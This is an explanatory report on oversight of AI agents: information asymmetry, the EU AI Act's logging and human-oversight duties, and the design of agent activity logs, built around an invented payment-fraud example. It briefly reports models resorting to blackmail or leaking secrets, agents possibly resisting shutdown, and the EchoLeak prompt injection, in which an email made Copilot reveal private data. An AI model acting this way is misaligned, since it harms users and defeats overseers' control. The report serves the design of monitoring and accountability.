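# Monitoring and records for AI agents, and the limits of overseeing fast and irreversible actions

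## The gap between what an AI agent does and what its overseers know

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can take an instruction such as "arrange my holiday", break it into smaller tasks, compare flights, draw up an itinerary and pay for the tickets. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model draws up the plan, external storage serves as memory, and software interfaces connect the model to search engines, company databases or payment services. Each request that an agent sends through such an interface, whether to read a file or to send money, is a tool call.

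People delegate work to AI agents so that they don't have to do it or watch it themselves. As a result, whoever must answer for an agent's conduct usually knows only part of it. Monitoring (watching an agent while it works or checking its work afterwards) narrows this gap, as does record-keeping (storing a time-stamped account of what the agent received, which tool calls it made and what those calls returned). Both have limits, and oversight is hardest when an agent acts too fast for a person to follow, for reasons nobody can understand, or with effects nobody can reverse.

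Several parties are involved in building, using and checking an AI agent. The model provider develops the underlying AI model. The system provider builds the agent product on that model, which includes writing its standing instructions and connecting its tools. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent into use. An overseer is anyone charged with checking the agent or its deployer, such as a supervisor on the deployer's staff, an auditor, a regulator or a court. One company can hold more than one of these roles.

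The information gap is the difference between what one party knows about an agent's conduct and what another needs to know. It exists between almost any two of these parties. A model provider has seen test results that the deployer has not. The deployer knows what it meant by its instructions, while the system provider can only guess. A regulator starts with less information than either, and Kolt points out that people outside the leading AI companies have little information about how those companies design and test their systems.

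An invented example gives a sense of scale. A retailer deploys an agent to pay its suppliers and keep the supplier records up to date. The agent reads invoices and emails, matches invoices to orders, edits addresses and bank details in the supplier database, and sends payments. It makes 40 tool calls a minute for 8 hours a day:

40 × 60 × 8 = 19,200 tool calls a day.

Of the agent's 19,200 calls, one in twenty (960) changes data and one in two hundred (96) is a payment. On average the agent makes a call every 1.5 seconds, changes data every 30 seconds and sends a payment every 5 minutes.

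Suppose the agent reads an email that appears to come from a supplier, replaces that supplier's bank details, and twenty minutes later pays an invoice into the new account. The retailer's finance manager checks the bank statement that evening and sees a payment of the right amount, on the right day, to a payee with the right name. She learns of the fraud weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

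### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists had a theory of this gap long before anyone built an AI agent. They call the person who delegates a task the principal, the person who carries it out the agent, and the gap between what the two know information asymmetry. It takes two forms, hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information exists before the work begins. A job candidate, for example, knows more about his own competence than the employer does, so the employer may hire the wrong person, a problem called adverse selection. Hidden action arises during the work, when the employer cannot tell whether the employee is doing the job properly, and the resulting problem is called moral hazard.

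Kolt finds both adverse selection and moral hazard in AI agents. A deployer who buys a general-purpose assistant may be unable to tell beforehand whether it can handle a specialised business task, or afterwards whether it did the task well or honestly. The two problems are harder to separate in software than in people, because a model that nobody can interpret is hard both to choose well and to supervise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) classes unobservable internal operations under moral hazard, but treats the black-box character of current models as the counterpart of adverse selection.

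None of this requires an agent with bad intentions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) derives the asymmetry from the premise that agents obtain information that is hard for the principal to observe and may not pass it on. The paper also raises the concern of deliberate misconduct, citing a report by the AI company Anthropic that models from every developer it tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to reach their goals. But the finance manager in the invented example would know just as little if the agent had misread an email. The chain gets longer when agents create further agents to help them. Kolt asks whether such a subagent should be required to report only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal, who may know even less about the subagent's work than the first agent does.

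How much is it worth to see more? The standard treatment is Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. In his model an agent, here a human one, privately chooses a level of effort *a*. Effort and luck together produce a payoff *x*, which both sides can see, and the principal pays the agent a share *s(x)*. The agent dislikes effort and dislikes risk. If the principal could observe *a*, a contract could demand the right effort, penalise anything else, and share the risk of bad luck in the best way. Since the principal sees only *x*, pay has to depend on results, and the agent ends up paying for bad luck as well as for idleness. The best available contract satisfies

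G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here G is the principal's utility, U is the agent's utility from money, and the primes mark their rates of change. The function f(x, a) gives the probability density of payoff *x* when effort is *a*, and fₐ is its rate of change as effort rises. The constant λ reflects the minimum the agent will accept, and μ reflects the need to motivate effort. The key term is the ratio fₐ/f, which measures how strongly a given payoff suggests that the agent worked more or less hard than expected. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so the contract must depart from ideal risk sharing in proportion to what the result reveals about the hidden action.

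In Holmstrom's worked example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. If the owner can observe the effort, the best contract pays a flat wage of 1/4, and the expected running time is 1. If the owner sees only when the machine breaks, the best contract pays as little as 1/16 for an immediate breakdown and more for a longer run. Even so, because the owner cannot see the effort, the expected running time falls to 1/2, and Holmstrom's measure of joint welfare falls by a quarter, from 3/4 to 9/16.

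Even partial information about an agent's actions is therefore useful. Holmstrom shows that any additional information about the action, however imperfect, can leave both sides better off. Economists now call this the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends it to settings where one of Holmstrom's mathematical shortcuts fails. *Information in moral hazard* (2025), a set of Duke University teaching slides, covers when a second noisy signal *y* adds value for a principal who already has *x*. It adds nothing if *x* already reveals everything about the action that *y* could. For the retailer, a second copy of the bank statement adds nothing, but a log entry linking the new bank details to a particular email helps a good deal, because the bank statement alone is equally consistent with a supplier who mistyped its own account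 number.

A signal with some value may still cost more than it is worth, and *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) points out that a principal has to quantify the benefit of precision before comparing it with the price. AI agents can record their own activity in detail automatically, so collecting the signal costs little. The main expense is reading 19,200 entries a day.

The other qualification is that Holmstrom's theorem depends on a contract with someone who cares about being paid. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk, because such an agent can take on all the gains and losses and then has every reason to act well unwatched. A payment agent has no money to cover a lost invoice, so this arrangement is impossible unless a system provider agrees to bear the losses. Holmstrom's theorem therefore applies directly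 to contracts among the companies and people around an AI agent. For the agent itself, the weaker claim is that information distinguishing good conduct from bad has value if somebody can act on it.

### Why the weight falls on monitoring

Law and economics offer three broad remedies when a principal cannot fully trust an agent. Kolt places incentives mainly before the work, monitoring during it, and enforcement after it. He argues that none of the three may work well on AI agents. Incentives and most forms of enforcement act through the agent's motives, which software may lack. Monitoring does not depend on motives, so overseers have to rely on it more, but Kolt doubts that it can do much when agents act at great speed and scale.

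Incentives such as profit shares, performance pay and penalties rely on the agent's self-interest, and Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue anything of the kind. A bonus would not motivate a payment agent. Engineers could try to make an agent care about money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver has observed that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has a problem of motive, but a customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation has a problem of competence, which no reward scheme will fix. Model providers do use rewards of a sort when they train a model, which is an important exception, but the retailer in the example has no part in that training and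 cannot repeat it each time a payment goes wrong.

Enforcement is not much more effective. A principal can end the relationship, seek legal penalties, or rely on informal sanctions such as damage to reputation. Fines, prison and damage to reputation do not deter a system that does not value money, liberty or its reputation. Kolt argues that ending the relationship may not be easier than dismissing an employee, because shutting an agent down may be disruptive where much depends on it, and some agents may be able to resist shutdown.

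Sanctions that fail against an agent can still work against the people and companies around it. A retailer can lose a lawsuit, and a system provider can lose its customers. Kolt relies on this when he discusses liability, although he concedes that it is difficult to allocate blame among those who design an agent, those who make it available and those who use it. Imposing these sanctions also requires facts about what the software did, so they depend on somebody having monitored the agent or recorded its actions.

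Legal scholar Eliza Mik, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in November 2025, doubts that the comparison with human agents deserves this much trust. She regards AI agents as computer programs of varying reliability and thinks that what Kolt describes as disloyalty may be a sloppy prompt or bad programming. She also wonders whether humans or AI agents are easier to control. Kolt partly anticipates the objection. He uses agency law as an analytical framework and accepts that, under the prevailing statement of American common law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. Mik's point matters for deciding who is responsible, since a faulty tool directs attention to its makers and users. But it does not shrink the information gap, because the finance manager still has only a bank statement whether the payment agent was disloyal or badly programmed.

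Kolt has doubts about monitoring as well, although he considers it essential. Without a detailed record of what went wrong, a principal can neither correct the problem nor guard against its happening again. But monitoring was imperfect even for human agents. Watching everything is too expensive, and people often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the work, so they also lack the skill to check it. Some conduct is hard for anyone to check. A client cannot know at the time whether an investment adviser's decision was sound, because there is not yet a standard for judging it.

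AI agents aggravate each of these difficulties. Their speed and scale make them more expensive to monitor. Some of their tasks have no clear measure of success. Kolt's example is running an online shop, where profit is easy to measure but fair dealing is not. Agents may also act in unexpected ways because they combine strong abilities with odd weaknesses, and a supervisor who does not know what a mistake will look like is less likely to spot one. Neither human nor AI monitors fully solve these problems, because human attention is limited and AI monitors can fail in ways similar to the agents they watch.

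Kolt ends his argument by pointing out that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. He acknowledges in a footnote that being watched may itself improve people's behaviour, but a deployer has no good reason to count on that with software. An alert about the changed bank details protects the retailer's money only if a person or system acts on it before the money has gone.

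### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this difficulty in *Science* in May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption, common at the time, that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that learned from the games they played and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them.

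Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that understanding it might take longer than the machine needed to finish its task. Criticism that came afterwards would be too late to prevent a disaster. He compared this to a driver who sees an obstacle but reaches for the brake only after the car has hit the wall.

Wiener then argued that the power to stop a machine, such as an off switch, is not enough, because the person holding that power also needs information about when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a neurological condition in which a patient may have perfectly sound muscles and still be unable to stand because he can no longer sense the position of his body. In the passage that Kolt and others quote, Wiener wrote that if we use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene"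 before it finishes, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

In this argument, an agent acts too fast when harm builds up before its overseers learn of it, even if that takes months. Wiener also described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The retailer has the same problem. The fraudulent payment takes moments, but discovering it takes weeks, and the agent may pay the same account again in between.

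Arthur Samuel disputed Wiener's claims in *Science* later the same year, in a reply with the word "refutation" in its title. Mik, writing 65 years later, agrees with Wiener on timing, arguing that technology acting autonomously at inhuman speed will prevent people from judging in real time whether its conduct is responsible. But she also concludes that AI agents should not, for now, run without ongoing human supervision. These positions are compatible only if supervision slows the agent down or concentrates on a small share of what it does. Wiener's remedy was to be sure of the machine's purpose beforehand. That advice is sound but very demanding, and it doesn't address what a deployer should do when information is incomplete or late.

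### What the information is for

Wiener was concerned with using information to stop a machine before it does damage. People who oversee AI agents also use information for other purposes, and what they need to know and how soon depends on the purpose.

Overseers need very little information to stop harm in progress, but they need it immediately. If someone at the retailer learned that the agent had just changed a supplier's bank details based on an email, they could hold the next payment without knowing why the agent made the change.

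To repair the harm, the retailer needs the old and new account numbers, the time of the edit, and a record of every later payment and the bank that received it. It also needs to know whether the agent altered other suppliers' records among the 960 changes made that day.

People also need records to hold someone to account and to learn from what happened. Months later, auditors, an insurer or a judge may ask whether the retailer allowed the agent to accept new bank details by email or the system provider shipped it with that setting, and whether anybody had warned them. They will want to know the reasons for what happened and who was responsible, as well as which tools the agent called. They will also want grounds for trusting a record kept by one of the interested parties.

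Speed, opacity and irreversibility each put some of this at risk. An action is fast, in the sense used here, if the agent finishes it before an overseer can notice and respond. It is opaque if an overseer cannot work out why the agent acted or whether it acted well, and irreversible if the deployer cannot undo its effects at acceptable cost. Discussions of AI agents often treat the three as one problem, as Wiener's sentence nearly does, but it is far from obvious that they do the same damage. Which of them prevents people from stopping a harm, which from repairing it, and which from finding out who should answer for it? If the agent pays a fraudster at 10.20 and the finance manager opens the log at 17.00, what can she still do with what she reads? Would it matter to a court that the payment took two seconds?

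## What the law requires of monitoring, records and human oversight

When the finance manager opens the log at 17.00, its usefulness depends on what somebody chose to record and, in some cases, on what the law required them to record. The most prominent rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use there. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that lawmakers wrote the Act before AI agents came into wide use, and argue that it is poorly suited to agents.

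The Act calls the system provider the "provider" and has separate rules for model providers. Nearly all its duties on logs, monitoring and human oversight apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, so a deployer or auditor first has to determine whether a system falls in that class.

### Whether an agent counts as high-risk

Most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as decisions or recommendations. An agent becomes high-risk in one of two ways. It can be a product, or a product's safety component, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. Or its intended purpose can fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access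 to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and elections.

The amount of money at stake is not part of the test. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. When Anthropic later tried the system at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Shopkeeping is not among the Annex III areas, so an agent like this could lose much more without the Act requiring anyone to keep a log of how it happened.

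Intended purpose is hard to apply as a test to software that can do many things. For example, a company may sell a general assistant as an office tool while its customers use it to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

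The guidelines leave many cases in doubt. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI applications. They also give their own examples, such as an agent that trains a company's staff on the job, which may or may not belong to the education category. The provider classifies its own system without prior approval, but national market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety, can reopen the classification later.

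The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, has since narrowed the product route. Software used only for user assistance, service efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A deployer that changes an ordinary agent's purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk also becomes its provider under the Act, with much heavier duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system, so a deployer that does so anyway may have to meet the heavier duties with no right to that help.

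### When the duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the products in Annex I.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by August 2030 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It will be hard to judge whether an agent's design has changed significantly, since its provider may replace the underlying model several times a year without changing anything else.

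The Omnibus cites late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, and a provider that follows these will be presumed to comply. In mid-2026, Gardhouse and colleagues expected the standards for high-risk systems in the fourth quarter of the year. They doubt that these will settle much for agents, because existing standards do not adequately reflect how agents differ from other software and because the standards committee's members come largely from industry. Until the standards arrive, a provider designing a log or a stop button has only the wording of the Act's articles to go by.

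### What the articles say about logs

Once an agent is high-risk, its provider and its deployer owe different things.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
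| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with authority |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after the sale |

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that help people recognise a risk or a substantial modification, and events that help the provider and the deployer with their own monitoring. The article lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. The appliedAI Institute, in *Record-keeping*,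 also finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record.

An agent's log that listed every payment but none of the emails that prompted them would arguably record the system's operation, but it would not help anyone trace a change of bank details to a forged message. An auditor who considers such a log inadequate has to argue from the article's purposes, because there is no list of required entries to point to.

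Article 19, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers in almost the same wording. Each must keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires of them.

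Who must keep the logs therefore depends on who controls them. If an agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably holds most of the logs, and Article 26(6) does not oblige the deployer to obtain copies. A deployer could comply fully while holding no logs, but it would then depend on the provider for any record of what its agent had done, unless it had negotiated access beforehand.

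### What the articles say about oversight and monitoring

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider builds them in or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place.

The article also sets out what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. Point (e) of the fourth paragraph requires that they can intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

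Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They also have a separate duty to report serious incidents immediately. A bank that follows the governance rules in EU financial services law is deemed to have met the monitoring duty.

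An organisation chart alone is not enough to prove any of this to an auditor. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests looking for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the events that trigger intervention, the route for escalation, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This professional advice has no legal force, but it is a sensible reading of a duty that covers authority as well as competence.

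After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance, from deployers or other sources, "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must supply guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. According to Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the aim is to let providers learn from experience and correct problems in time, including those in systems that continue learning after release.

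### Whether these rules fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the oversight rules on several grounds, and the wording of the articles supports some of their objections better than others.

They first argue that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but that deployers need not carry out those measures. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but the authors think this general obligation does not clearly cover setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as requiring deployers only to observe passively and to suspend use if a risk appears.

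The natural reading of the Act is that a deployer may choose how to implement the provider's oversight measures but not whether to. Article 14 refers to measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational steps to ensure that it follows those instructions. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If the instructions require a person to approve every change to a supplier's bank details, a deployer that lets the agent make such changes without approval is not following them.

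A narrower version of the criticism still holds, because the deployer's duty depends on the provider's instructions, and a provider that wants to sell agents has little reason to require expensive supervision. Article 26(5) also doesn't specify how often a deployer must check the agent. For an agent that makes 40 calls a minute, a weekly review is very different from a live alarm, but the article would allow either if the instructions did.

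The objection to Article 14 goes deeper. Gardhouse and colleagues think it rests on the naive assumption that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that halting it or reversing what it did is technically feasible. They cite the speed and opacity of agents. (Whether stop buttons and rollbacks work on agents at all is a separate technical question.)

The best defence of Article 14 is that it sets a condition for selling a high-risk system, without assuming that every system will meet it. If a provider cannot build an agent that people can oversee effectively, the provider may not sell it for high-risk uses. The article requires effective oversight during the period of use, in proportion to the system's autonomy, but it does not require a person to follow each step as it happens. A provider could try to achieve effective oversight by making the agent slower, restricting its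 tools or having it wait for approval before certain actions.

The strength of this defence depends on who judges whether oversight is effective, and in most cases the provider does. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires no regulatory approval before sale and requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances. "As appropriate and proportionate" is reasonable wording for a rule that covers everything from exam-marking software to border control, but it also lets a provider conclude that very little oversight is appropriate for a fast agent. Without standards, an authority that disagreed would have few specific requirements to cite. This criticism is stronger than the one about deployers, although it is more about weak checking and vague terms than about a mistaken premise.

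Gardhouse and colleagues also object that model providers' disclosure duties are too thin. A system provider needs to know a good deal about the underlying model to help overseers interpret an agent's output or to warn them of its limits. Yet the same article mentions a catch-all duty on model providers to supply what companies building on their models need for their own compliance. The Omnibus version of Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of an AI model within it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully.

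This is a strong right to information on paper, but a small software company may struggle to obtain generous terms from one of the few firms that make leading models. Even a generous contract cannot cover everything, because a model provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once somebody connects its model to particular tools and data. When Gardhouse and colleagues were writing, 24 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the voluntary code of practice for model providers. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little concrete guidance in it on how to keep an agent under control, apart from a brief reference to making a model's reasoning visible.

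### Guidance in Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, has addressed the speed of agents more directly. On 3 July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and technology companies, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. The reason, according to *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* in the trade publication FinTech Global (2026), is that agents work too fast for hands-on human oversight to be practical. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework sets out how a financial institution can authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record decisions before the agent carries them out. It covers agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit.

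The AI Act requires that people be able to intervene and that logs exist, but it lets the provider decide where in the process a check belongs. The Singapore framework puts both the check and the record before the action. In the invented example, that could mean a reviewer sees the new bank details before any money moves. The framework is not binding, however. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), describes it as an industry white paper that proposes a framework.

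The Monetary Authority's more general guidelines on AI risk urge institutions to apply controls in proportion to their exposure. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive of the database company MongoDB, defends that approach. It cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. This is a single case, and the executive's company sells software to businesses building such systems, but the finding shows why a deployer would rather review a large transfer to a new payee than every routine update.

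The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, has made no new rules for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It relies mainly on two existing, binding regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for what happens in their areas. If a bank's agent goes wrong, a named executive must therefore explain what reasonable steps they took, even if no rule mentions agents.

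In 2026 the Mills Review, the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, left both regimes unchanged. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how the regimes apply to autonomous AI. The FCA is also preparing a publication on good and poor practice in the use of AI, due before the end of 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects it to become the FCA's practical benchmark. Such examples do not create obligations by themselves, but a firm that has ignored published examples of poor practice will find it harder to show that it took reasonable steps.

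### Classifying the payment agent

Suppose the retailer is in the EU and bought its agent from a software company, which designed it for paying suppliers and built it on another company's model. The retailer is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The agent is an AI system, but it is not a safety component, since a wrong payment endangers nobody's health or safety. Paying trade invoices also falls outside the eight areas of Annex III. The agent is therefore not high-risk, and Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 and 72 do not apply to it, now or after December 2027. The Act does not require anyone to log any of the 96 payments it handles each day.

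The retailer and the software company must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although since the Omnibus they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. If the agent writes to suppliers itself, the software company must design it so that recipients know they are dealing with an AI system. The model provider must document its model for the companies that build on it. Outside the Act, data protection law covers the bank details of suppliers who are individuals. Tax law requires the retailer to keep its invoices and payment records, usually for years, but these will show the payment to the fraudster without the reason for it.

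Small changes to these facts could alter the result. If the retailer had bought a general-purpose assistant to handle invoices, and the assistant's provider had not properly excluded high-risk uses, the Commission's draft guidelines might class the assistant as high-risk. Read literally, Article 26 would then bind the retailer, even though it uses the assistant only to pay bills. The result could also change if the retailer asked the agent to rate its freelance suppliers and drop the poor performers. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's performance in work-related relationships, so the agent would probably become high-risk, and the retailer could count as its provider because it had changed the agent's purpose.

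If the agent were high-risk and the retailer controlled its logs, the minimum retention period would cover, at five working days a week for 26 weeks:

130 × 19,200 = 2,496,000 tool calls,

including 124,800 changes to data and 12,480 payments. The retailer would also need a competent person with the authority to stop the agent. Even then, the forged email would not clearly trigger the duty to suspend, because that duty concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the retailer has lost money. Six months of logs would be enough if the real supplier complained within weeks, but not if an auditor noticed the payment a year later.

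For the agent as the retailer actually bought it, the retailer has to settle in its contract with the software company what the agent records, who holds the record, how long they keep it and how quickly the retailer can see it. The Act does not set any of these terms if the contract leaves them out.

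## What an agent's activity log should contain

Since the AI Act does not require a log for the payment agent, the retailer and the software company have to design one themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of learning where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Agent identifiers show other people that they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. All three methods reduce privacy to some degree and can concentrate power in the companies that run agents.

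### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

An identifier is attached to an agent's outputs, for example as a watermark on an image or a short line in the header of a tool call request. The simplest kind shows only that an AI agent is involved. A more specific one identifies a particular agent and may come with an "agent card", a file that could list the underlying model, the agent's tools, permissions and goal, and the people and companies behind it. A retailer's bank could use the card to check that the agent is allowed to make payments. If people complained that an agent was running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

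An agent card can also reveal a good deal about the customer to every website the agent visits. Identifiers could concentrate power too. If banks and shops turned away agents without an identifier from an approved company, people would have to use the approved companies, even ones that logged far too much or did not support the customer's language. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards. They point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites, as a possible model for certifying identifiers. An agent could still avoid the identifier system by clicking and typing on a website as a person would.

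Real-time monitoring informs the company that runs the agent, which can see everything going in and out, and the owner of each tool, who sees only the requests to that tool. It doesn't have to store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful messages without keeping the chat history. This matters to businesses that don't want a supplier holding their confidential documents. But an instant check catches only problems that are obvious at once, such as a payment over a limit or the use of a forbidden tool. It might well miss the retailer's change of bank details, because updating supplier records is part of the agent's job. Monitoring also lets the company running the agent interrupt its customers' business, so Chan and colleagues suggest that customers could have the right to ask for a human review.

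Logs contain the most information and intrude most on privacy. When an agent does much of someone's work and shopping, its log is close to a record of that person's life. Agents may also be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through the companies that run them, and Chan and colleagues worry that governments or those companies could abuse this. They have a similar worry about cloud companies that rent computers to customers who run their own agents. A few of these companies dominate the market, so watching all their customers would come close to watching much of society.

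Much of the later work consists of draft standards and prototypes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews several drafts current in September 2026. One of them, AIMS, comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. In AIMS, a separate system called an authorization server issues each of an agent's permissions as a "grant" that others can verify. The draft requires audit records to reveal tampering and to contain at least seven fields. These include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log with only these fields could show that the retailer's agent requested a payment but not whom it paid. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, asks for those details in its 2026 list of risks for agents.

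Some logging products already exist. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of agents on long tasks, cites Microsoft's audit logs for its Copilot assistants and several small open-source logging projects.

### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask what information would explain an incident. They sort the causes into system factors, such as the model's training and its standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent came across; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out its choice wrongly. The standing instructions help an investigator identify system factors, while the user's request and the emails or web pages the agent read help identify contextual ones. The model's actions,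 its reasoning trace (the text it writes while working out what to do) and the log's timestamps help identify all three kinds of cause.

They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts don't establish whether the model failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those faults need different fixes. To find out which occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's output and reasoning trace, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

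The table below shows what one of the retailer's log entries would need to cover, using an invented entry for the fraudulent payment. If the agent starts work at 9.00 and makes 40 calls a minute, it changes the bank details at 10.00 on its 2,400th call and pays the invoice at 10.20 on its 3,200th.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 3,200 on 6 October 2026 |
| Time | Sent 10:20:00, answered 10:20:02, from the shared clock |
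| Agent | Supplier-payment agent 01, software version 4.2 |
| Model | Exact version and settings, from the provider's reply |
| Instructed by | Finance manager, standing instruction 7: "Pay matched invoices when due" |
| Prompt and context | Full text in file 3200-A; includes invoice 2291 and supplier record 417 |
| Source of bank details | Entry 2,400 at 10:00:00, after email 88; old account ended 0352 |
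| Reasoning trace | File 3200-B |
| Tool | Bank payment interface, version 3 |
| Arguments | Pay €8,640 to Hartley Packaging, account ending 4471, reference 2291 |
| Permission in force | Payment policy 3: matched invoices up to €10,000 |
| Approval | None; policy 3 requires none below €10,000 |
| Subagents | Subagent M2 matched the invoice to an order; see entry 3,196 |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, bank reference 55120; invoice status changed from "due" to "paid" |
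| Previous entry's hash | 9d07…c2 |
| This entry's hash | e41b…8a |

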